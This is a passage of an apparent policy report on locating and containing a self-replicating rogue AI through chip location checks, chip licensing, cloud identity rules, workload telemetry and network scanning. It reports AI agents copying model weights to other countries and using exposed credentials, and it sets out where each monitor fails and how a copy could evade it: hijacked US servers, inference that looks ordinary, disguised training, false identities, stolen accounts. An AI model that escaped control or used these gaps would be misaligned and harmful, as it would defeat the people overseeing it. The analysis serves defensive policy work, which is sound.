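Location verification checks a chip's position remotely. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km per second, and the signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

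A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

The chip is usually much closer than that, because some of the delay comes from indirect cable routes, routers, and the time the chip takes to sign its reply. A chip 500 km away would also take 10 milliseconds to reply if the cable followed an 800 km route (8 milliseconds there and back) and the equipment added 2 more. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a chip that replies slowly could be near or far. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second and so raise the limit to 1,500 km.

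With several landmark servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so for that accuracy the unexplained delays must total less than that. A circle with a 20-mile radius still covers about 3,300 square kilometres, more than the area of Luxembourg.

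This is often good enough for catching smugglers. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland, even on the cautious limit. It is much harder to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or in a Malaysian data centre just across the water.

The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key from a chip in Shenzhen to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could answer promptly, and the chip would appear never to have left Singapore. Designers therefore have to store the key where neither software nor the chip's owner can read it. The random number stops anyone from preparing the signed reply in advance. Bill Foster, a US congressman, physicist and former chip designer, described such a scheme, with trusted "sentinel" modules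 sending the challenges, in a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*.

### What is in place at the end of 2026

Nvidia has a location-tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* (The Decoder) describes it as optional software that works without GPS and uses the GPU's confidential-computing features, which protect data from whoever runs the machine. The tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors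 more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are still there.

That is probably a small share, since Nvidia sells millions of these chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that declines. The signed reports work only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

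The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. A House committee approved it on March 26, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July its supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office. The Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, first publicly endorsed the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed to join the package. The act hasn't become law yet, but it probably will, because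 Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The version offered in June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The requirement could be met with timed signals, on-site audits, or regular statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. Commerce would be allowed but not required to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry. Rehman would make that record compulsory and notes that stronger mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the act passes.

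The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster said Nvidia's own representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing. But Nvidia now plans to impose a version of the tracking on its own customers, so it has become hard to argue that it is infeasible.

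The Commerce Department has also tightened export rules without waiting for Congress. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, Martin reports. A related rule took effect on November 19 and covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. An overseas data centre needs a licence once it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Data centres already over the limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply.

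An H100 scores roughly 15,800 points on the usual US export-control measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is sensible for stopping a company from training a large model, but high for a rogue AI. At sixteen H100s per copy, 760 could run 47 copies of the trillion-parameter model described earlier.

### How many chips are already missing

Estimates of AI chip smuggling are poor. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025, largely from public reports, that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. That range is wide, and the estimate is now two years out of date.

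Court cases give firmer numbers for smaller parts of the trade. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to The Daily Perspective's *US Senators Demand Suspension of Nvidia Export Licences as Smuggling Case Unfolds* (2026). If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000 to $500,000, that comes to 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or about 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025) describes an earlier case in which prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals over a scheme to send chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

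These chips are missing from American records, but their owners in China presumably know where they are. To find a rogue AI on them, US investigators would need Chinese authorities to help and the owners to admit to having them.

### Spotting data centres from outside

If records don't show where the chips are, investigators can look for the data centers that house them. A campus drawing hundreds of megawatts needs rows of cooling units, backup generators and usually its own substation, all visible in commercial satellite images. Analysts can estimate the site's power from the cooling equipment, check the estimate against planning permits and grid connections, and calculate how many chips the site could power. A DGX B200 server needs up to 1.8 kW per GPU, so 100 MW could run about 56,000 GPUs at full load, or fewer if it also has to power the cooling.

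Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre but not from a single server. A 100 MW site that covers ten hectares gives off about 1,000 watts per square metre, as much as strong midday sun delivers. The Landsat satellites measure heat in squares about 100 metres across. One DGX B200 server adds only 1.4 watts per square metre to such a square, and most of that leaves as warm air, so no satellite will pick it out.

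In between, there's no sharp cut-off. At a few tens of megawatts, a building may still be recognisable as a data centre, but a picture of the roof won't show whether it holds AI chips or a bank's records. A one-megawatt site, which uses about as much power as a hospital, has little that would be visible in satellite images. Yet after allowing for cooling, it could power around 50 of these servers, each able to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model.

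Electricity companies can detect smaller loads than satellites can, especially a sudden jump at an address that used to need little power, but they can't tell what causes it. In 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit with suspicious heat and wiring, expecting a cannabis farm, and found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. A rogue AI that moves into a working data centre needs no new building and may not increase the centre's power use much.

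### What tracking would show about a rogue AI

Unlike a smuggler, a rogue AI doesn't need to move chips, because it can run on a server that stays where its owner installed it. During the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so even a perfect registry would have listed those chips at the right address throughout, with no sign of a problem.

The table shows how location checks apply to the places where a copy might run. The last column is based on the June text of the Chip Security Act.

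| Where the copy runs | What a location check would show | Would the act cover the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked server in the United States | The correct address | No, it exempts chips in the country |
| Server rented from a foreign cloud company | The company's address | Yes, if the export or transfer came after the rule |
| Hijacked older server abroad | Often nothing, since older chips can't sign reports | Probably not, unless someone moves or resells it |
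| Smuggled server | A missing or suspicious reply | Yes, if it left after the rule |
| Gaming computers and Android boxes | Nothing | No, it covers only data-centre chips |

Only the smuggled server sets off an alarm. The exemption for chips in the United States matters most, because the country has more AI computing power than any other. In Palisade Research's experiments, agents copied models onto H100s and A100s, both too old for Nvidia's signed reports. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, as wanting exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Knowing the country is useful to a customs officer, but it leaves a very large area to search for a server.

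A registry would be more useful once other evidence had narrowed the search. If network records led investigators to a hosting company, they could look up how many capable chips the company had and at which sites, so they would know when they had checked them all. In an emergency, a government could also use the registry to contact every owner of a large GPU server and ask them to inspect it. Without a registry, the government would first have to find out who the owners are.

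### Limiting how much a rogue AI could run

Defenders of tracking can reply that it helps even if some copies are never found. Large models need scarce hardware. If authorities know where most of it is and its owners monitor what it runs, a rogue AI can use only the rest.

If 100,000 H100s were unaccounted for, they could run at most 6,250 copies of the trillion-parameter model, at sixteen chips per copy. A million could run at most 62,500. Even the smaller number is worrying because one running copy can serve many agents at once, but a tenfold difference in computing power would matter to anyone trying to contain the AI. Smuggled chips also already have users, who might object to losing them.

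The most important condition is that someone watches what the chips are running. A rogue AI could still use a chip at a known address if nobody does. Whether cloud companies can watch is a separate problem.

The limit also fails for small models. A 30-billion-parameter model fits on one gaming card, which anyone can buy in a shop. Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness grade to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. They hope a monitoring scheme could leave such machines alone, except where advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computing. A rogue AI running on thousands of home devices would fall under that exception.

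### Chips that need a licence to run

A stronger proposal would require each chip to have a valid licence to operate. CNAS set it out in 2024, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* summarises it. In a typical design, a regulator or the manufacturer signs a digital licence that names the chip and gives an expiry date. A protected part of the chip checks the signature, and if no new licence arrives before the old one expires, the chip stops or slows down.

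Expiring chip licences could stop copies that nobody has found. A smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out, provided the issuer refused to renew it. Hijacked servers are harder to stop because their innocent owners would keep renewing their licences. Defenders would have to either identify which chips to cut off or refuse renewals across a whole company or region, which would stop legitimate work along with the rogue AI.

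It is also hard to choose how long a licence should last. With 30-day licences expiring on different dates, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the issuer decided to stop it. By comparison, Palisade's agents copied a model to three other countries in under three hours. Daily licences would stop chips much sooner, but a day-long failure at the issuer could then shut down every honest user as well.

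No government requires such licences yet. Reuters reported that Foster originally planned to have regulators write rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. According to Newsroom America, he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. By contrast, nothing in the Huizenga text of the Chip Security Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or any location mechanism that needs hardware changes. Versions of the licensing technology exist, but CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attackers, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the technology in all of those chips. Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness grade to controlling chips through this kind of hardware feature.

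The security objection is serious, especially when the opponent is an AI that is good at hacking. Anyone who broke into the licensing system could license stolen chips or cut off everyone else's. The system would be a single point of failure for much of the world's computing, including the computers defenders were using to fight back. Splitting the signing keys between several organisations would reduce this risk but would also slow an emergency shutdown.

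How much privacy chip owners keep depends on the design of the licensing system. A licence server has to identify the chip requesting renewal, but it doesn't need data on what the chip is computing. Regular renewals would still show the issuer how many chips each company was running, and location checks would show where they were. Many companies treat this information as a trade secret, and some governments treat it as a military secret.

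The hardest objection to meet is that a government that can switch off a rogue AI's chips can abuse that power by switching off a rival's chips, or an ally's during a trade dispute. China was suspicious of Nvidia before any such system existed. In August 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) noted the accusation, which Nvidia denied. Buyers who fear a foreign off switch have a reason to choose chips without one, and those chips would be outside the licensing system when defenders needed it.

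## Can cloud providers tell who is renting and what is running?

A rogue AI with no hardware of its own would probably rent computing time or steal it. The trillion-parameter model described earlier needs two eight-GPU servers, which dozens of cloud companies rent out. The cloud company holds the customer's account, takes the payment and runs the machine, so it is better placed than anyone else to notice something wrong. But no general US law requires it to verify its customers' identities, and a rogue AI's servers would behave much like a start-up's.

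### The identity rule that Commerce never finished

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and the US government has been trying to extend that duty to cloud companies since January 2021. That month, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out processing power, storage and other basic computing services. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the draft rules in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

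The draft had three main parts, according to the law firm Blank Rome's summary, *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. American providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a written programme for identifying foreign customers. Commerce could cut off particular foreign people or places. Providers would also have to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, such a report would contain the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

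The identity checks had no minimum spend, so they would have covered even a foreigner renting one small server. The training reports would have covered only large models, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical threshold later. Neither duty applied to American customers. Providers would have had to determine whether a customer was foreign, but a rogue AI with a convincing American identity could have avoided any further checks under the rule.

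Nearly three years later, Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as proposed. In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 Biden order behind the training reports, but his own 2021 order still supports the identity checks.

Washington has since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit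 Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers tell the department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

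Commerce issued a rule in November 2026 without waiting for either bill. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's licence threshold for Chinese companies is about 760 H100s' worth of computing, and it applies across "linked" data centres that share work and to a company's ultimate parent as well as the company itself. To comply, a data centre has to know where its largest customers have their headquarters. It wouldn't ask that about a rogue AI renting sixteen GPUs through a company registered in Delaware.

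Other countries have gone further in some respects. China's 2017 cybersecurity law requires people to give their real names when they sign up for internet access or register a domain name, and Chinese cloud companies routinely check customers' identities. The European Union's nearest equivalent is a rule in a 2022 directive that makes domain registries verify who registered each name. The EU's AI Act regulates the developers of large models but does not make cloud companies identify their customers.

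### How far an identity check would get

In the July attack on Hugging Face, identity checks would have led investigators to innocent people. The agents used a Modal customer's container, a storage account with a leaked login, and the servers of OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer. The people who opened these accounts could all have passed a bank's identity checks, because they were real and had done nothing wrong. Knowing who they were would still have helped, because an investigator could have phoned them.

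Front companies are harder to detect. To test identity checks, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed about 3,700 company-formation agents in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company anonymously. Nearly half of the agents who replied did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth asked for none. A bank or cloud provider that later checks a company formed this way will find real registration papers.

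Banks themselves often miss invented people. In 2019 the US Federal Reserve cited an estimate that lenders' usual fraud models fail to flag 85 to 95% of applicants who are probably "synthetic", meaning their identities combine real and made-up details. The estimate came from ID Analytics, a fraud-detection firm that sold a competing product, so the true figure may be lower. In 2024 a reporter for 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a $15 computer-generated picture of a British passport.

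An applicant who keeps trying can get past even a good identity check. If each provider turns away 90% of false identities, and each decision is independent, an AI that applies to ten providers has a 65% chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.9¹⁰). After twenty applications, the chance is 88%. Providers could lower these odds by telling one another about the applicants they refuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers already exchange some information to prevent fraud.

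Resellers weaken the check further, because the company that owns the servers knows only the reseller, not the reseller's customers. The 2024 draft would have made foreign resellers of American services run their own identity programmes, so the check would have been only as strong as the laxest programme. The draft would not have covered foreign companies renting out their own servers under their own names, but the November rule does, because it applies to American-controlled chips wherever they are.

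The checks are still useful. They hindered the models in the RepliBench tests, and they leave a dated payment record that investigators can use later. Heim and colleagues think that providers have so few very large customers that they could investigate them as thoroughly as banks investigate high-risk clients, including who ultimately owns them. That would work for a customer renting 20,000 GPUs, but it would be impractical for firms renting sixteen, because there are thousands of them.

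### What a provider sees without reading anything

Providers collect a good deal of data for billing and maintenance. The table is based on work by Heim and colleagues, who drew on privacy policies and on interviews with six providers.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
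| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Group of servers | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Single server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Content | Code, data, settings of the model | No | The provider normally can't inspect it |

The last row matters most for a rogue AI. A provider can close an account within minutes, but Heim and colleagues concluded that in 2024 it could not block a particular model everywhere on its servers, such as an AI that behaves like a computer worm, without looking at customers' code or data. A provider told to remove every copy of a model would first have to find out which customers were running it.

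### Why training shows up and a single copy doesn't

Most research on classifying workloads (the jobs that customers run) looks for training, in which a developer creates or adjusts a model. Large training runs are hard to miss. Biden's 2023 order told developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so such a run takes

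10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That would keep 20,000 H100s busy for nearly five months and cost $170 million or more at the rental prices given earlier, so a provider could spot the customer from billing records alone. Heim and colleagues add that the chips work at a steady rate, send each other data in recognisable patterns and exchange little with the outside world.

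Smaller training runs can also be detected. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second that Nvidia chips already keep, including those for power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, including 867 training runs and 352 inference runs, in which a finished model answers requests. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

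This works because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as having the model only read it, since the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. The extra computing uses energy, which someone can spread out or mix with other work but can't avoid without training less. Rahman and Tajdari also tested disguised training runs. When the disguise was new to the classifier and the disguise's designer had studied how the classifier worked, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the runs.

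The counters are trustworthy only if the person under suspicion doesn't control them. On a typical rented server, the provider controls the layer beneath the customer's software, so the risk is lower than on a machine an intruder has taken over. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on counters by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cables. From five seconds of readings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from the classifier's training data. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. However, they tested only one H200, and someone has to install and guard the probe. For cases where neither the server nor the chip can be trusted, Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, found that changes in timing and memory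 delays can also reveal how heavily a GPU is being used.

Neither classifier can find a copy of a rogue AI that is running but not training anything, because the correct label for its workload is "inference", the same as for a company's customer-service chatbot. The classifiers would help if the AI began training a successor.

To find a rogue copy, a provider would need to know which model was running and who was asking it questions. Providers can partly identify the model. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE, which distinguishes families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy by reading much more detailed counters. It also adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-second job would take 13 to 54 seconds. No provider could run WAVE on every server, though it might on a few suspect servers. Knowing the family may not be enough, because thousands of honest customers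 run the same open models that a rogue AI might use.

Barnett and colleagues gave data-centre-level monitoring their highest readiness grade and monitoring through software their lowest. The 2026 experiments suggest that they somewhat underrated software for catching forbidden training. Their top grade for data-centre-level monitoring looks generous if the task is to find a few servers running inference.

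### What encryption takes away

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or moving over a network. Confidential computing also protects data while the chip is processing it, inside a sealed part of the hardware that the provider's staff can't read. Lu reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell this, and that customers can keep the encryption keys to themselves.

The provider of a sealed server can still see how many chips the customer rents, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. But it can't examine the disk and memory to find the weights, as it could on an ordinary server if it had good reason and legal authority. It can only ask the customer for an explanation or switch the machine off. In an emergency, the provider could still stop a copy that it couldn't identify, but it would have to cut off many innocent customers too.

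The same technology could eventually help defenders. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use it to prove what they are running without revealing their data. A hospital, for example, could show that its sealed server holds an approved medical model. If most honest customers did this, defenders would only need to investigate the much smaller group who couldn't.

### Ten thousand false alarms

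Suppose somebody did build a good test for rogue AIs. A provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and rogue AIs control 50 of them. The test catches 99% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others:

true alarms = 50 × 0.99 ≈ 50

false alarms = 999,950 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about 1 flag in 200 is right. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each one, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 125 people. During that time the copies keep running and may spread.

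This problem doesn't show up in the published accuracies, because about 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training. With so many training runs to find, 97% of their alarms were right. If a test for rogue AIs had the same error rates, it would raise about 30,600 false alarms among the million accounts, and only 1 alarm in 620 would be right. Heim and colleagues made a similar point about earlier classifiers, whose 5% error rate may be far too high when each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Nobody has measured these rates for rogue AIs, since there are no known rogue accounts to test on.

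A second test helps a lot if it is independent of the first, meaning that innocent accounts that fail the first test are no more likely than other innocent accounts to fail the second. Suppose the second test is as good as the first, and the provider investigates only the accounts that fail both.

| | Rogue accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
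| Both tests, independent | 49 | 100 | 1 in 3 |
| Both tests, but half of the innocent accounts that fail the first also fail the second | 49 | 5,000 | 1 in 100 |

The odds that a random account is rogue start at about 1 to 20,000. Each independent test that flags the account multiplies those odds by 99 (99% divided by 1%), raising them to about 1 to 200 after the first test and 1 to 2 after the second. The provider then has about 150 accounts to look at, which is 75 hours of work.

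The table's bottom row is closer to what a carelessly chosen pair of tests would produce. A new start-up running its own AI agents day and night would fail a test for unusual GPU use, and might well fail a test for odd working hours for the same reason. Signals from different sources are better, such as GPU use combined with the payment record or with a complaint from a company attacked from one of the provider's addresses.

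Narrowing the search first works just as well. If network records pointed to a hosting company with 2,000 customers, one of them rogue, the original test would very probably flag the rogue customer, along with about 20 false alarms. A small team could check them all in an afternoon. The test is useful once investigators have some idea of where to look, but screening everybody all the time is a poor way to find a rogue AI.

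### Stolen accounts

A rogue AI could avoid both the identity check and the bill by using somebody else's account. Criminals already do this, and when they use the account to reach large language models (LLMs), security companies call it LLMjacking. One of the earliest reports, Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024), describes thieves with stolen cloud logins who could target ten hosted AI services, including a version of Claude. Sysdig, the security firm that found them, estimated that such a theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

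These thefts happen quickly. For Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers deliberately leaked working Amazon cloud keys on public code repositories, a text-sharing site and Reddit, and strangers tried them after 17 minutes on average. In another case, Sysdig found an intruder who had taken a login from publicly readable storage and moved through 19 identities in the victim's account. The intruder used the victim's hosted models and started GPU servers for training, so a stolen account can provide servers to run weights on as well as access to someone else's model.

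Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case that CrowdStrike investigated. In May 2026 a thief used a stolen key to access a company's AI models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, apparently on behalf of paying customers. The service's automatic limit on requests then slowed the thief without anyone having to recognise the theft.

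Published accounts document the speed of these thefts better than their duration. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security firm Darktrace caught one in June 2026 while the intruder was still looking around. The account had made a type of request it had not made for at least three months, and the request came from an address in Vietnam, although the account's activity normally came from Amazon's own addresses. Other thefts last much longer. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials on Hugging Face in May 2026, and OpenAI did not disclose it until August. A victim who checks only the monthly bill could take weeks to notice.

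Shivam lists sudden bursts of requests, unfamiliar models or regions, and activity outside office hours as warning signs. To spot them, a provider has to compare an account's activity with its past use. This works for a stolen account, but a newly opened one has no history, so the provider depends on the identity check. Volume is also a weaker clue for a rogue AI than for a thief who sells access. The burst in CrowdStrike's case came to about 1,700 requests a second, whereas nobody would notice one agent sending a request every ten seconds from a busy company's account.

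A company that hosts a model can see the requests sent to it, which gives it an advantage over one that only rents out servers. In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that a group was using stolen customer keys to make images that broke its rules, and it later sued them. A host might detect a rogue agent the same way if the agent asked a hosted model how to get into a stranger's network. Once the agent has its own weights on a rented server, there are no requests for an outside company to read.

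### Who pays, and who gets watched

The industry's main objection to the 2024 draft was cost. Fixed costs such as writing an identity programme and training staff fall hardest on small firms, and i2Coalition, the trade group that submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), has mostly small or medium-sized members. The draft's broad scope made the problem worse. According to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, it would have covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain-name services as well as servers.

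Requiring identity checks only for rentals above a threshold would address much of this. A customer who rents eight H100s spends about $500 to $800 a day, so even a $50 check would add little. But a threshold that high would miss a small model on a single rented GPU, and it would exempt the cheap relays and storage that made up much of the footprint in July. Defenders have good reason to want a rule without a threshold, but Congress and the Commerce Department seem unlikely to impose one on every small web host before a serious incident.

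The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the provider has to hand over. Lu argues that American courts would probably accept reports of basic facts, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long. Demands for encrypted content would be much harder to defend, and forcing a company to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment as compelled speech. The 2024 draft raised a harder problem by asking providers to report models based on what they might be capable of, which providers can hardly judge without looking inside. Lu also warns that a provider may count as the government's agent if it searches customers' data only because the government wants it to. Relying on records the provider already keeps for billing and fraud is legally safer.

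Supporters of monitoring reply that chip counters and power readings don't expose anyone's data. That is mostly true of nine counters read once a second, but less clearly true of finer measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp, who took ten million readings a second, cite other researchers who used physical signals to recover a model's design and even reconstruct users' text. A regulator that installs such probes should limit how finely they measure. This need not reduce accuracy much, since the classifier did nearly as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

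Suspending every flagged customer would also harm innocent ones. Even with two independent tests, the provider would shut down 100 innocent customers to stop 49 rogue ones. That might be right during an attack on a power grid, but on an ordinary day it would drive customers away, so the provider needs a quick appeal process. A rogue AI could also appeal, probably persuasively, so the decision should rest on something harder to fake than a letter, such as a visit to the customer's office.

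## Can network traffic show where an AI is running?

No cloud provider can check on a copy running on a hijacked office server or a home computer, but the copy usually still has to send and receive data. Internet providers, data centres and website owners keep records of that traffic. Encryption hides the contents, so the records mostly show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much.

### What network operators record

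A flow record is like a line on an itemised phone bill. It lists two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes and packets (the small units in which networks carry data). Large operators often log only a sample of packets, such as 1 in 1,000. At 1,500 bytes per packet, moving the trillion-parameter model takes about 670 million packets. About 670,000 of these would be in the sample, so the transfer would be hard to miss. Moving the 15 GB model would still leave about 10,000 packets in the sample. But a compromised host that exchanges five packets with its controller every ten minutes adds only 720 a day, and on about half of all days the sample would contain none of them.

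Before a computer contacts a website, it normally looks up the site's IP address through a domain-name server, and the server's operator can log the lookup. If a machine looks up a model-sharing site and then downloads 15 GB, it probably downloaded a model. But many unrelated services share the same delivery networks, so an IP address alone often doesn't identify the service. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built software that looks for unapproved AI agents on company computers. For services on shared networks, the software could identify a connection's destination only while the lookup was still in the computer's cache, which was one to five minutes.

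Servers also present certificates to prove that they own their domain names. Public logs list nearly all the certificates that browsers accept, and two servers with the same certificate probably have the same operator. Finally, anyone can scan the internet by sending a request to each of the 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older numbering system, and noting which ones answer. IPv6, the newer system, has too many addresses to try them all.

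| Record | A copy being moved | A copy answering queries | A host receiving instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records | A large transfer, which could also be a backup | Small exchanges that look like web browsing | Repeated contact with one address, if the sample includes it |
| Domain-name lookups | The site that supplied the weights, if it has a name | The name of a hosted model service | An unusual name that several hosts look up |
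| Certificates | Nothing | The server's domain name, if it has one | Other servers with the controller's certificate |
| Scans | A new model server, once it is running | A model server that is open to strangers | Some known types of control software |

A model and harness on the same machine produce none of the traffic in the third column, because their messages never cross a network. Canale and Soulis make this point about models that employees run on their own laptops. The last column also has limits, because instructions can arrive in traffic that looks ordinary. In July the compromised workers at Hugging Face got theirs from the company's own website, which they would be expected to contact.

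### Counting open AI servers

Ollama is a popular free program for running open models. By default it accepts requests only from its own machine, but it requires no password, so anyone can use it once its owner opens it to the internet. The security firms SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts exposed to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026).

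Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned daily for open Ollama servers for a year and found 152,137 addresses, but only 13,254 answered on an average day. About a quarter of the addresses each appeared on only one day. Some of this turnover probably comes from internet providers giving the same machine a new address, so the yearly totals don't show how many machines there were.

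The totals probably also include decoys. In *Ollama Drama*, Censys found that more than half of the open hosts were in one Amazon network, and suspected that many of these were decoys because they offered an implausible number of different services at once. Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds had grown 63% in nine months.

For a defender looking for a rogue AI, almost every server on these lists is a false alarm. Nobody has measured the exact rate, but if a rogue AI controlled 50 of the 16,059 servers that Xu and colleagues found on their last day, that would be only about 1 in 320. The scans would also miss most copies. A copy that takes requests only from its own harness doesn't respond to outside requests, and home routers usually block scanners from reaching the computers behind them.

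Even when a scan finds something suspicious, it may be hard to tell whose it is. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16 to 19% of the hosts in its study, depending on the method. Xu and colleagues found a domain name registered for 43% of the addresses in theirs. Only 14% of the addresses completed the encrypted web connection needed to read a certificate.

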